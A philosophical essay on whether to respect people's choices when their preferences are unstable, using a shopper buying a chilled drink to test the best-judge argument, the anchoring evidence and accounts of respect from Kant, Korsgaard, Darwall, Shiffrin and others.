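# Reasons to Respect People's Choices When Their Preferences Are Unstable

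## Unstable preferences and the usual reason for deference

Respect for people's choices is a basic commitment of liberal political philosophy. Economists also rely on it when they judge a policy by what people would choose for themselves. The most common defence is that people know what suits them, so their lives go better when others let them choose. Since the 1970s, psychologists and behavioural economists have challenged this defence with evidence that people often choose differently when a detail of the setting changes, even if it has no bearing on the options. Other reasons for respecting choices, some much older than this evidence, do not require choices to be good guides to anyone's welfare.

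In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, the economist Robert Sugden (2005) describes going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. The shopper is thirsty but normally dislikes sweet drinks, and neither consideration is clearly stronger. He buys one. Sugden then supposes that people like this shopper respond to where a shop places its goods, which marketing experts know but he does not. Had the cans been on a lower shelf, he would still have seen them but would not have bought one. Nobody lied to him about the drink. Because he found the decision hard, he may even suspect that he would have chosen differently on another afternoon.

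The purchase is weak evidence that the drink was good for him. Yet most people would find it odd if the shopkeeper refused to sell it for that reason, and the explanation isn't obvious.

### Choices and preferences

A choice is what a person selects, does or instructs. In *Respect for what?*, the philosopher Kalle Grill counts any action as a choice if the person believes they could have done something else. A preference is a state of mind. Grill follows Daniel Hausman in treating it as an all-things-considered comparison of options, which may draw on moral principle, prudence and passing impulse.

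A person's choice can conflict with his preferences. John Stuart Mill imagined a man who starts across a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. The man chooses to cross, but he does not want to fall into the river. The shopper, by contrast, does prefer the can when he takes it. But his preference is context-dependent, meaning that it varies with features of the setting that seem irrelevant to the options, such as their order, the default or the height of a shelf.

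A shopkeeper who refused to sell the shopper the drink for the shopper's own good would be acting paternalistically. Paternalism means putting one's own judgement in place of another person's, for that person's good, on a matter that is theirs to decide. A shopkeeper who stops stocking sweet drinks because they lose money is not acting paternalistically, even if the shopper ends up healthier.

### How unstable choices are

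Sugden cites two measurements of different things. The first is how often people reverse a choice when it is repeated. He puts the probability that a person will answer differently when facing the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes at about 25 per cent, a figure he takes from experiments by Chris Starmer and himself (1989) and by John Hey and Chris Orme (1994). This is a rate per repeated choice, so it does not mean that a quarter of people are fickle and the rest steady.

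A reversal rate of about 25% is compatible with people mostly knowing what they want. If a person picks their favourite with a fixed probability *p* on each occasion, independently, the chance of a reversal is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which comes to 0.25 when *p* is about 0.85. Such a person would depart from their favourite about one time in seven, whereas someone who tossed a coin each time would reverse half the time. Since nothing in the setting changes between the two answers, the reversals are evidence that preferences are unsteady, but they don't show that preferences depend on context.

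For context dependence, Sugden cites an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. Ninety students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to an unpleasant noise over headphones. Each then turned the first three digits of their social security number into a sum of money, so that 678 became $6.78, and answered whether, hypothetically, they would hear the noise again for that sum. Next, they stated the smallest payment they would actually accept for 100, 300 or 600 seconds of it. A computer drew a random price, and students whose minimum was below it heard the noise and received that price, so nobody had a reason to overstate or understate their minimum. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those above it asked for $5.76, or 62 per cent more.

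Sugden reports this accurately, but two further results narrow what follows from it. The same students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, among them missing a bus by a few seconds and finding that the milk has gone off, and their social security numbers made no detectable difference to where they placed it. In a companion experiment Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students what they would pay for various goods. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard and the lowest fifth offered $16, yet over 95 per cent of the class valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The students' sense of which thing was better, or worse, held up well. What the number moved was the rate at which they turned that sense into money. (Cash is not the whole story, since Ariely and colleagues also report the effect when people traded one unpleasant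 experience against another.)

These effects may be smaller than the original experiments suggest. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated one of the noise experiments with 116 students in Bologna. They used a simpler version than the social security one, where the experimenter just names a sum of 10 or 50 cents before asking for a price. Average asking prices rose from 19.6 cents to 25.2, compared with a rise from about 40 cents to about 60 in the original. The proportional effect was roughly half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even that gap appeared only when they cut down answers above a dollar, as the original study had done.

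Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), a post on their blog Data Colada, that the Bologna result was too imprecise to count against the original. It was consistent both with no effect and with one much larger than the original, and nearly half the asking prices were 10 cents or less, which left them little room to fall. That seems right, and Maniadis and colleagues themselves warned against drawing much from one small experiment.

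Pooled evidence is a better guide. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect. It was smaller than in the early reports, and larger when the number shown was not random. A social security number is an obviously random cue, so the 62 per cent is probably towards the high end. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, found a large average effect across 2,601 results, even after allowing for publication bias, but they included many kinds of numerical judgement, not only prices.

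Ariely has had two papers retracted, which is another reason not to rely on the 2003 paper alone. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), a psychology journal withdrew the second, a 2002 paper on deadlines that he co-wrote, after Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson found evidence of data tampering. Neither retraction concerns the noise experiments, but the data from the experiment that the Bologna group repeated no longer exist, so nobody can check them for tampering.

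Arbitrary cues do change what people will pay or accept, but the effect that has held up is moderate on average and smaller than the headline figures. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person may have a range of acceptable prices for a bottle of wine, say $5 to $30, and no settled figure within it. The decision is easy when the price is outside that range, but within it an irrelevant number is enough to settle the matter. This fits the case of the shopper. Placing a drink on a higher shelf can sell it to him if he is undecided about it, though presumably not if he would loathe it.

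### The best-judge argument

Deference means letting a person's choice settle a matter, instead of counting it as one piece of evidence about their good. The usual argument for it runs as follows:

1. People know better than others do what is good for them.
2. Their choices reveal what they know.
3. Anyone who wants another person's life to go well should act on the best evidence of that person's good.
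4. So others should defer to people's choices.

Maniadis and colleagues write that normative economics, which evaluates outcomes and policies, rests on the premise that choices reveal "true" preferences, unaffected by the setting. Sugden explains that for preferences to serve as a standard of value in this way, they would have to be coherent and also stable under experience and reflection, a condition he takes from the philosopher David Gauthier. He calls preferences that pass both tests "considered". In his examples, Tom's preferences are incoherent because he takes an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over an apple, a pattern that no ranking of fruit by value could produce. Jane's are unstable because at ten in the morning she strongly prefers pasta for her evening meal and at half past ten she strongly prefers chicken, though nothing about the meal has changed.

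When people's choices depend on context, it is harder to infer from those choices that they know what is good for them. Suppose the drink would do the shopper the same good from either shelf, but he buys it only when it is on the upper one. Unless buying and not buying are equally good for him, one of those responses is a mistake, and the purchase alone does not show which. Onlookers also cannot tell sound choices from shaky ones by examining them individually. Sugden points out that asking prices of $3.55 and $5.76 both look sensible, and that the influence of the social security number appears only when somebody compares many people. He also takes seriously the more radical possibility that there is no considered preference beneath the shifting ones.

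One reply is that people's preferences appear unstable only while they are inexperienced. On the economist Charles Plott's "discovered preference" hypothesis, people have stable underlying preferences and find them through practice and feedback. Sugden describes the evidence as mixed. In the experiments of Ariely and colleagues, students who had started from different sums still gave different prices after nine rounds of pricing the noise. When students bid against each other in an auction, each group's bids converged around its own price, and the groups that had started from a high sum stayed well above those that had started from a low one.

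A better reply is that other people may be even worse judges. Someone who picks their own favourite 85 times in a hundred may do much better than a stranger who has to guess, and shoppers' mistakes are no evidence that shopkeepers are reliable. This justifies a good deal of everyday deference, but it makes deference depend on who judges more accurately. Once someone else has better information about what is good for the shopper, the same reasoning supports setting his choice aside.

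Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose arranging the setting so that people choose what is better for them "as judged by themselves", an approach made famous by their book *Nudge*. Sarah Conly defends coercion as a way to help people end up where they want to be. Grill has some sympathy with the aim of satisfying preferences, but objects that both proposals lack a theory of why we should respect any preference once it turns out to depend on context.

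### Reasons that do not depend on what was chosen

A vote counts whether or not it is good evidence about who should govern, so voting does not work like the best-judge argument. Suppose two people vote for the same candidate. One read every manifesto. The other ticked the top name and would have ticked a different one had the names been listed in reverse order. The election official counts each ballot as one vote, and would do the same for any other candidate.

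Philosophers call this kind of reason content-independent. It is a reason to comply with a choice because of who made it, whatever they chose. Such a reason can still have conditions: the official rejects a ballot from someone who is not on the register, and a threat or a bribe may void a vote. Other considerations may also outweigh it. But it can apply even if the choice is unwise or the person would have chosen differently in another setting.

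The example shows only that such reasons are possible. A vote counts because electoral law gives it a fixed weight, partly to be fair to the other voters, and no comparable law applies to buying a can of lemonade. Anyone who thinks the shopper's purchase deserves similar treatment has to explain what, other than a law, gives us a reason to respect it.

They also have to say how much the reason demands. For Grill, respecting a choice means taking oneself to have some reason to see it carried out, which may call for keeping out of the way, stopping others from interfering, or helping. These demands need separate arguments. A friend overrides the shopper's choice by pulling the can out of his hand, but not by declining to lend him the money. Before lending it, the friend might reasonably ask whether he will still want the drink in five minutes, since helping takes some money or effort and leaving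 him alone takes almost none. The shopkeeper falls awkwardly between these cases because he can block the purchase by doing nothing. A duty not to override someone's choices could therefore be quite strict even if the duty to help carry them out were weak or absent.

In this debate, a ground is a consideration that explains why a choice should be respected. Grill divides liberal grounds into Kantian ones, which appeal to the dignity of rational beings, and Millian ones, which appeal to well-being. The evidence against the best-judge argument also seems to weaken Millian grounds, although Mill also valued a life of one's own choosing, and this ground may be less vulnerable. Stephen Darwall starts from people's standing to make demands on one another. Liberal neutrality forbids the state to favour one view of the good life over others. Sugden holds that people can value the opportunity to satisfy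 their wants as they arise, whether or not those wants are stable.

Any of these grounds can protect the shopper only if it explains what he must be like for his choice to count and how a duty follows from that. It must also specify whom the duty binds, whether the shopkeeper, the friend or only the state, and how much of the duty remains once everyone, including the shopper, knows about the shelf.

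## Kant's dignity of persons as a reason to leave choices alone

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), now usually called the *Groundwork*, Kant distinguishes price from dignity. A thing has a price if an equivalent could replace it, and dignity if nothing could. A can of lemonade has a price, since another can or the money back would do as well. A person has dignity, so no amount of benefit to others makes up for treating that person as expendable.

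Kant attributes this dignity to humanity, by which he means the rational capacity to set ends, or decide what to pursue. His rule is to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He ranks the ends that people happen to choose much lower, because their worth is only relative to somebody's particular desires. The drink matters because the shopper wants it, but the shopper's own worth does not depend on what he wants.

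Dignity is therefore a promising ground for respecting unstable choices. The shopper's capacity to set ends does not shrink when somebody moves a shelf. Ralf Bader argues, in *The dignity of humanity*, that dignity is better understood as a status than as a value. On this view, a person with dignity is one of those for whom any acceptable principle must be able to hold. Dignity would then be a little like a place on the electoral register, which does not depend on how well a person votes. But the shopper's status does not by itself settle how others should treat his choice of lemonade.

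### Kant's autonomy and the modern idea

Kant says that autonomy is the ground of dignity, but he does not mean personal autonomy, so the shared word does not close this gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that Kant means the will's capacity to give itself the moral law independently of appetite and happiness. Every rational being has this capacity in full. Personal autonomy, the modern idea, is the ability to reflect on one's desires and live by the ones that are authentically one's own. People have it to different degrees, and an immoral person can have a high degree of it.

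O'Neill (2003) points out in *Autonomy* that Kant ascribed autonomy to principles of action, not to individuals or ways of choosing. A principle is autonomous if it has the form of a law and could hold for everyone.

The shopper bought the drink because he was thirsty. Everyone could adopt the principle of quenching their thirst with something they have paid for, so Kant would permit the purchase. He would also permit walking past the cabinet. But the fact that both are permitted does not oblige other people to protect whichever one the shopper picks. A Kantian who wants to establish a duty to respect everyday choices needs a further argument, and there are two main candidates.

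### From setting ends to respect for ends

Christine Korsgaard, one of the most influential recent interpreters of Kant, starts from what people take for granted when they act. Simplifying the account in Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, her argument runs:

1. Anyone who pursues an end treats it as worth pursuing.
2. Merely wanting it is not enough to make it so, since people can step back from a desire and reject it. Their rational choice of the end is what gives it worth.
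3. In acting, then, they credit themselves with the power to make things worth pursuing.
4. Others have the same power, so consistency requires crediting them with it too.

The last step extends respect for people's capacity to set ends to the ends themselves. Noggle (1999), in *Kantian Respect and Particular Persons*, citing the Kantians Korsgaard and Thomas Hill, describes this as respect "rubbing off" onto the ends. The resulting duty requires everyone to avoid treating others in ways to which those others could not possibly agree, and to further others' ends as far as they can, provided the ends are not immoral.

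Paul Guyer objects to deriving a value from a commitment. Even if someone must value their capacity to choose in order to be an agent at all, they can still ask why they should care about being an agent. Replying that agency is valuable assumes what the argument was meant to prove. Korsgaard answers that nobody can opt out, because even deciding not to act is a way of acting. That may silence the person who asks, but it doesn't obviously show that agency is valuable rather than something we cannot help valuing.

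Even if the argument works, its scope depends on what counts as setting an end. Noggle suggests that an agent treats desires as candidate ends, screens out the irrational and immoral ones, and adopts the rest. If the screening is light, almost any permissible aim becomes an end, including the shopper's drink. If setting an end requires real deliberation, a man who simply reached for the can may not have set one. Noggle points out that this stricter reading has an absurd result. Someone who carefully works out the best time to fetch a chocolate shake has set an end, while a parent who never chose to be devoted to the family has not, so getting the milkshake would deserve more respect than the parent's devotion.

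The light reading is more plausible, but it treats all permissible ends as equal. Noggle could give up learning tennis without much trouble, whereas giving up his family's welfare as an end would change his whole approach to life. Yet both ends come from the same capacity, so Kantian respect applies to them equally, like "a mass mailing" addressed to anonymous occupants. This suits the shopper as long as he only wants others not to interfere, but it is a defect once he wants help, because a friend with one free afternoon needs to know that some ends matter more than others.

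The argument also gives little guidance on where the shopkeeper should put the drinks. If others have a reason to respect the customer's pursuit of a drink because he chose it, that reason begins only when he chooses. Before he reaches the cabinet, getting the drink is not yet an end of his that the shopkeeper could respect or thwart, and it would never have become one if the cans had been lower down.

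### Independence from other people's choices

In the Doctrine of Right, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant asks what people may be forced to do or refrain from doing. He says everyone has one innate right, simply by virtue of their humanity. This is a right to freedom, meaning independence from constraint by another person's choice, so far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. In a passage Erkan quotes, Kant says this right includes a person's being "his own master".

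Arthur Ripstein, whose *Force and Freedom* (2009) is a leading study of Kant's legal philosophy, reads independence as a relation between people. A person is independent if they, and nobody else, decide what purposes their body and belongings will serve, regardless of how many options they have or how often they get what they want. In another essay, he imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything spotless. You are no worse off and may never find out, but the stranger has still wronged you because he used what is yours for a purpose you did not set.

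On this view, an owner's rights don't depend on whether his purposes are good. Kant remarks that when someone buys goods for his own trade, whether he will profit is not part of the question of right. Similarly, once the shopper has paid for his drink, a friend who pulls the can out of his hand violates his independence, even if he would have chosen differently had the can been on a lower shelf, or made his choice by tossing a coin. His right to independence requires only the capacity to set ends, which the law in practice represents by a threshold of mental capacity.

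The right also holds against the state. In a 1793 essay, Kant wrote that the greatest despotism imaginable is a government that treats its subjects as children and decides for them how they should be happy.

This argument avoids Korsgaard's claim that choosing a drink gives it value, but it may still need a moral foundation. Guyer argues for one in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, where he describes Right as the condition of embodied persons who can set their own ends and cannot avoid one another on a finite surface. Someone could accept this description and still ask why such persons are entitled to independence. If the answer is that their humanity has dignity, we return to the doubts about where that dignity comes from.

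A more practical limit is that Ripstein's Kant can explain why nobody may confiscate the drink, but not why it would be odd for the shopkeeper to withhold it for the customer's own good. The can belongs to the shopkeeper until he sells it. If he refuses to sell, the shopper still controls his own body, his money and everything else he walked in with, so his independence is intact. Where the shopkeeper places the cans doesn't affect the shopper's independence either, since the goods and the shelves are the shopkeeper's.

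### Benefiting people on their own terms

The second part of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* deals with duties that nobody may enforce. One is a duty to promote other people's happiness, and Kant says that those people decide for themselves what their happiness includes. A helper may not force a gift on someone because it fits the helper's idea of a good life. Kant makes exceptions for young children and the insane. But he adds that a helper may refuse people many things they think will make them happy, if the helper disagrees and they have no right to demand them.

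The friend therefore need not lend the money for the drink, and can refuse because he thinks sugar is bad for the shopper. The shopkeeper need not sell it either, but he may not take the shopper's money and give him mineral water instead. For Kant, other people's judgement of what is good for the shopper can be a good reason to withhold their help, but it doesn't entitle them to impose anything on him.

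A Kantian could add that the refusal seems odd because the shopkeeper, by opening a shop, has invited the public to buy at the marked price. Refusing to sell to one adult, for that person's own protection, is insulting even if it violates no property right. This is plausible, but it depends on what customers may demand of shopkeepers, so it is closer to Darwall's reading, which treats dignity itself as a standing to make demands.

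Unstable preferences also make Kant's rule harder to follow. He tells the helper to use the other person's idea of happiness, but the shopper seems to have two where sweet drinks are concerned, one for each shelf. The rule stops the friend from substituting his own idea, but he can't use it to choose between the shopper's two.

### Framed choices and passing impulses

Everything so far assumes that the shopper really chose. Someone might think that the shelf determined the choice, and an argument of Korsgaard's seems to support this worry. *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard 2008) argues that an action belongs to a person only if it comes from the person as a whole, and not from some force at work in them. It then considers someone who wills with no generality at all, which Korsgaard calls particularistic willing.

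This is a stranger condition than it sounds. As Smith (2005), in *Willing and Normativity*, explains, people who decide each case on its details are not particularistic willers, and neither are people who always follow their strongest desire, since both are following a general policy. Particularistic willers are taken over by this desire, now, without seeing it as an instance of any type, and then by the next one. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a review of Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution*, reconstructs her argument against the possibility of such willing:

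1. A being that identifies only with its impulses, and with no principle for choosing among them, is not an agent but "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
2. A particularistic willer identifies only with its impulses.
3. So a particularistic willer is not an agent.

If framed choices were like this, there would be nobody whose choice others could respect, but the shopper's choice is very different. He bought a cold drink because he was hot and thirsty, and he could see the same reason on any similar afternoon. In Garnett's account of Korsgaard, willing a principle universally commits a person to regarding the act as worth doing in all relevantly similar circumstances, but not to doing it every time. Someone who finds both buying and not buying acceptable can buy from the upper shelf and walk past the lower one without giving up any principle.

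Korsgaard herself describes a much less steady person. Jeremy, a student, sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and heads for it, but meets a friend on the way and goes to a bar instead. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having had his beer and in too much pain to study. Each new impulse keeps him from carrying out the one before. Korsgaard thinks Jeremy is badly disunified, yet she allows that he has a principle, which is to treat whatever he feels inclined to do as a reason, and that this makes him more than a heap of impulses.

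She compares agents with houses. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house. Garnett doubts that she is entitled to this comparison, because her argument seems to allow nothing between having a principle and having none. The shopper counts as an agent even if Garnett is right. If agency comes in degrees, he has a good deal of it, and if it doesn't, he is fully an agent because he has a principle.

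A customer who picks up a can while thinking about something else is a harder case, since the shelf looks more like a force working on him. But an agent probably does not need a general principle to act. A commenter on Smith's post imagines seeing a dessert at a party, wanting it and eating it, with no thought about desserts in general, and that looks like an ordinary action. Garnett uses a more serious example from Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption but cannot bring herself to sign the papers. She does not think that other mothers should do the same, or that she would do it again with another child. It would be very strange to say that she did not act, since her refusal expresses so much of her character.

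Korsgaard (2024) still maintains in *How We Can Be Free* that conformity to the principles of practical reason is part of what makes something an action. But the dispute is about cases far more extreme than the shopper's. Evidence that shelf placement and arbitrary numbers sway people counts against the quality of their preferences. Their behavior would have to be much closer to a reflex to show that they had not chosen.

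### O'Neill's principled autonomy

O'Neill's reading of Kant casts doubt on a different assumption, that choices as such have a claim to respect. On her account, which she calls principled autonomy, moral duties come from asking which principles everyone could adopt. Not everyone could adopt a principle of coercing or deceiving others, because those coerced or deceived lose the ability to act on it themselves. Coercion and deception are therefore wrong, but this argument doesn't show that a choice, such as picking lemonade, has special importance just because someone made it.

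In practice, O'Neill's account protects the shopper from much the same treatment as Ripstein's does, since nobody may grab the can or lie to him about it. Her account is also hard to undermine with behavioural evidence, because the fault lies in the principle of the person who interferes, however stable or unstable the shopper's preference was. The drawback is that his choice gives nobody a reason to help him get the drink. If the friend lends him the money, she does so out of concern for his happiness, and his choice is only evidence of what would make him happy.

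Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, objects that principled autonomy leaves it unclear what to do about personal acts that conflict with it, and that respect for personal autonomy loses its force once the "personal" is dropped. He instead separates autonomy from dignity. Autonomy, for him, requires critical deliberation about fundamental values, so someone who deliberates only about fashion and gardening does not have it. But he argues that forcibly stopping a competent adult from doing something irrational or self-harming offends their dignity, even though the act was not autonomous. People therefore have a right to be left alone in such choices, while autonomous projects also deserve active support.

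This fits the difference between grabbing the shopper's can and declining to pay for it better than a single duty of respect would. Barilan's case for leaving people alone is weaker where it depends on humility about our own judgement, because he admits that some behaviour is so plainly foolish, even to the person doing it, that humility would be misplaced. In those cases the argument has to rest on dignity alone.

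### Velleman on dignity and deference

Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, argues that dignity can forbid deference to a person's choices. He had cancer when he heard a fellow philosopher who smoked defend the right to live and die smoking rather than quit and merely survive. Velleman accepts that others should generally defer to a person's considered judgement about his own good, even when they have reason to think it mistaken. But he denies that they owe the same deference to a person's judgement about his own dignity.

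Velleman distinguishes what is good for a person from the value of the person. Following Darwall, he holds that what is good for someone is what it would be rational to want for that person's sake, and that it is worth wanting only if the person is worth caring about. Because the importance of these benefits depends on the person's value, nobody can trade that value away for them. A person is also not the final authority on his own value, because he has it as one of us. If he denies having this value, he cannot also claim that others should accept his denial out of respect for him. Velleman concludes that people have no right to sell themselves into slavery, and that it is wrong to end one's life merely because one is not getting enough out of it.

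Frances Kamm replies that someone in unbearable pain could recognise the great value of being a person and still decline the honour. Velleman answers that dignity is not an honour, or any other benefit to the person who has it, so he is not entitled to decline it. He suspects that Kamm's example persuades because pain that fills a whole life leaves the sufferer unable to choose any end except relief, and so has already destroyed his dignity. That would justify some of the same deaths, but not because the patient chose them. In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman says that a person's will is usually impaired in just those circumstances.

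The reply to Kamm succeeds only if a person's value is independent of their interests. Velleman argues that anyone who cares about someone's good presupposes this, because otherwise it would not matter whether the person did well or badly. But one can agree that people matter in themselves and still think that caring about them includes letting them decide when to stop. Velleman leaves some room for this view. He says that wrongful conduct does not necessarily permit others to interfere, and he does not snatch cigarettes out of people's mouths. But he rules out encouraging or assisting such conduct, which is why he regards the tobacco industry as immoral.

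Buying lemonade raises no such issue, because the shopper is not treating himself as something with a price. But Velleman asks for deference to a person's considered judgements about their own good, and a purchase that depends on the height of a shelf hardly expresses one. Yet his reason for deferring even to mistaken judgements is that overruling a person usurps their role as the primary agent of their own affairs. A friend who takes the can away usurps the shopper's role, no matter how little thought the shopper gave to buying it.

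## The standing to demand that others let you decide

If a friend pulls the can out of the shopper's hand, the shopper will probably say "Give that back." He expects the friend to return it because what he drinks is up to him, and he doesn't need to add that one sugary drink will do him no harm. Stephen Darwall builds his account of dignity on complaints like this. In his view, a person's dignity includes the authority to make demands of other people and to hold them to account for ignoring those demands.

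### The broccoli case

*The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (Darwall 2006) compares how parents may treat a daughter at different ages. When she is small and refuses a healthy meal, they may give the refusal little or no weight in itself, though they should consider her welfare, including how unpleasant the meal will be for her and what insisting will do in the long run. If she comes back to stay in middle age and they tell her to eat her broccoli, her refusal should settle the matter, and Darwall thinks it would be objectionable even to keep urging her.

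Darwall thinks that what an adult daughter eats is for her to decide, whether or not she decides well. He accepts that adults do better when they run their own lives, but this is not his reason. He supposes that her parents have already weighed the value of her independence against the value of green vegetables, and have concluded that she will be better off eating the broccoli, even if they have to nag her into it. He thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, and also that they have had "one or two thoughts too many" in working this out.

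Darwall distinguishes autonomy as a benefit from autonomy as a demand. Followers of Jeremy Bentham value autonomy only as a means to pleasure, while Mill seems to count it as a part of happiness. On either view, autonomy is one benefit among others, and a large enough gain in health could outweigh it. Autonomy as a demand is a person's authority to insist, within limits, that others let her make her own choices.

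Darwall suspects that people are drawn to theories that tell governments to satisfy preferences because of this authority, not because of welfare. People can care a great deal about things that do little for them, such as the state of the planet after their death, so preferences are not a good measure of welfare. He conjectures that counting preferences appeals to people because they think everyone should have a kind of "vote" in matters that concern them. He offers no historical evidence for this, but it would explain why refusing to sell the shopper his drink still seems odd once we know about the shelf.

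### Demands, reasons and accountability

The daughter could try to persuade her parents that she will be better off choosing her own food. Like advice, this would point out a reason that they already had, and that anyone who cared about her would share. Or she could tell them to back off, which would give them a reason that depends on her authority to make that demand. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, because it could not exist unless one person could address it to another.

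If the daughter has authority over what she eats, her demand that her parents stop nagging is a valid claim and not just a request. It gives them a second-personal reason to stop and makes them accountable to her, so if they carry on, she may complain and they ought to apologise. Conversely, if the parents are answerable to her for nagging, she must have the authority to hold them to account, and so the authority to make the claim. Darwall concludes that authority, claim, second-personal reason and accountability each imply the other three.

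These links clarify the idea of a claim, but they don't show that anyone has one. Parents who deny that their daughter has this authority will also deny that they owe her an apology. Darwall acknowledges that people can be mistaken in assuming authority, and he leaves the argument that everyone has it to his book *The Second-Person Standpoint*.

In *Kant and the Second Person*, Schaab sets out that argument with an example in which Arnold is standing on Bella's foot and she tells him to get off. If she threatened him, she would appeal to his wish to avoid something unpleasant. By making a demand, she instead tries to get him to see that it is legitimate and to act on it freely. That makes sense only if Arnold could make the same demand of himself, so there must be a standpoint they can share from which the demand is legitimate. Darwall infers that anyone who makes demands of others is committed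 to treating them as equals, with the same basic authority to make demands in return.

So the chooser must be able to make claims, recognise other people's claims and hold himself to them. Darwall calls this second-personal competence, and the shopper has it whichever shelf the cans are on. As Darwall admits, this competence can't fully explain respect, since people also owe some respect to the wishes of children and others who lack the full capacity.

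### Interfering with one person to protect another

The authority to make demands also affects what kind of duty other people have. Suppose you could interfere with A's choice, and seeing it would shock B out of interfering with C in exactly the same way. If interference is simply a bad thing that everyone should try to reduce, you have no reason on balance to leave A alone, because there will be one interference whatever you do.

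But A can tell you to stop, and saying that C will benefit does not answer A's objection. Darwall says that A's claim gives you a reason not to interfere yourself, even if doing so would prevent someone else from interfering. Philosophers call such a reason agent-relative, because stating it requires mentioning the person who is to act. "Do not interfere with others" is agent-relative, whereas "minimize interference" is agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same goal.

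Darwall allows that other considerations may outweigh this reason, so he is not committed to leaving A alone if interfering would benefit a thousand people. But he distinguishes a duty to respect people's choices from a duty to maximise choice. A friend who confiscates the shopper's drink cannot defend herself by saying that this saved several other people's drinks.

Everyone has this duty, so the daughter can address her demand to her parents, and the shopper can address his to the friend, the shopkeeper or a government official without showing that he has a special relationship with any of them.

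### Claims and testimony

Darwall's most useful argument for unstable choices compares deciding what to do with deciding what to believe. If a witness tells you that the car was red, you may believe it on her word. But your reason to believe her depends on her eyesight. If you learn that she is colour-blind, you no longer have much reason to believe her, and she cannot demand that you continue to.

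Practical reasoning would be similar if it were only a matter of working out which act has the best results, a view Darwall finds in the philosopher G. E. Moore. The daughter's refusal would then be a kind of testimony about the value of broccoli, and her parents could disregard it if she were a poor judge. But when she tells them to stop, she assumes they can comply simply because they accept her authority, whatever they think of the results. So Darwall writes that practical claims "are not discountable" merely because they are a poor guide to what is valuable. Even when someone's ends have little independent support, others have some reason not to interfere with that person's pursuit of them, and perhaps to help.

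The best-judge argument treats the shopper's purchase as evidence of what is good for him. The evidence about shelves and social security numbers shows that his purchase is an unreliable guide, but not that someone else is entitled to decide what he drinks. Darwall does not discuss context-dependent preferences, but his argument should cover an end that someone adopts because of the height of a shelf, since that is another end with little independent support.

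Having better judgement doesn't give other people authority over the shopper either. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that someone normally has authority over you if you would act on your own reasons better by following their directives than by relying on yourself. According to Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, Darwall replies with the example of an expert in Chinese cooking. You may cook a much better meal by doing whatever the expert says, but the expert isn't entitled to insist that you do. The same goes for parents who know a lot about nutrition.

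### Shiffrin on substituted judgement

Darwall credits Seana Shiffrin with the point that paternalism is troubling mostly because it substitutes one person's judgement for another's, not because it takes away freedom as such. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* reports that Shiffrin's definition adds that the paternalist assumes her own judgement is better. It also drops the requirement that the paternalist act for the other person's good, since she may be trying to affect anything legitimately under the other's control.

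Paternalism in this sense can happen without coercion. In one of Shiffrin's examples, someone asks for help putting up shelves and you refuse because you think it would be good for him to learn carpentry. Paternalism can also happen when both people agree about what is good. For example, a smoker might say she wants to quit, and you might hide her cigarettes without permission because you agree with her but doubt her willpower.

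Shiffrin counts some cases as paternalism even though nobody in them is thinking of the person's good, but few philosophers follow her. In one such case, a park ranger stops a climber from attempting a dangerous route because an accident would devastate the climber's spouse. In another, someone at a conference interrupts a questioner because he thinks he can put the question better. The interruption is insulting in much the way that paternalism is, but calling it paternalism stretches the word.

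Unlike Ripstein's version of Kant, Shiffrin's account can explain what is odd about a shopkeeper who refuses to sell a customer a can of lemonade for the customer's own good. The philosopher Jonathan Quong doubts that it can handle such refusals. If he refuses to lend someone £50 for fear that they will spend it on heroin, the money is his own, so he does not seem to be taking over the borrower's decision. Begon replies that the lender is trying to influence what the borrower does with their own body, which is the borrower's business. Similarly, the shopkeeper owns the can but is using it to control what the customer drinks.

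However, the customer objects to the reason for the refusal, and he would have no such objection if the shopkeeper were keeping the last can for himself. This limits what the account can protect, because the customer goes thirsty either way. The account also makes the friend's refusal to lend money paternalistic if she refuses because sugar is bad for him, though Kant would permit her refusal. Whether it is also wrong depends partly on which matters belong to whom, and Begon points out that Shiffrin doesn't explain how to determine that.

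### Groll on letting a person's will settle the matter

A doctor can follow a patient's wishes and still treat him paternalistically. Daniel Groll, whose view Begon also describes, starts with a relative who must decide on treatment for a patient who is not competent to decide. The patient doesn't want the procedure. Forcing it on him would distress him, and his life may go better if his will helps to shape it. The relative might reasonably decide that these considerations outweigh the medical benefits and refuse the treatment. The patient's will is then decisive because it outweighs the other considerations.

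A competent patient would resent a doctor who reasoned like this, even if the doctor reached the result the patient wanted. He expects his refusal to end the weighing. Groll calls a will that works this way structurally decisive. It silences or excludes the other considerations rather than outweighing them, at least as reasons for the doctor to act against the patient's will.

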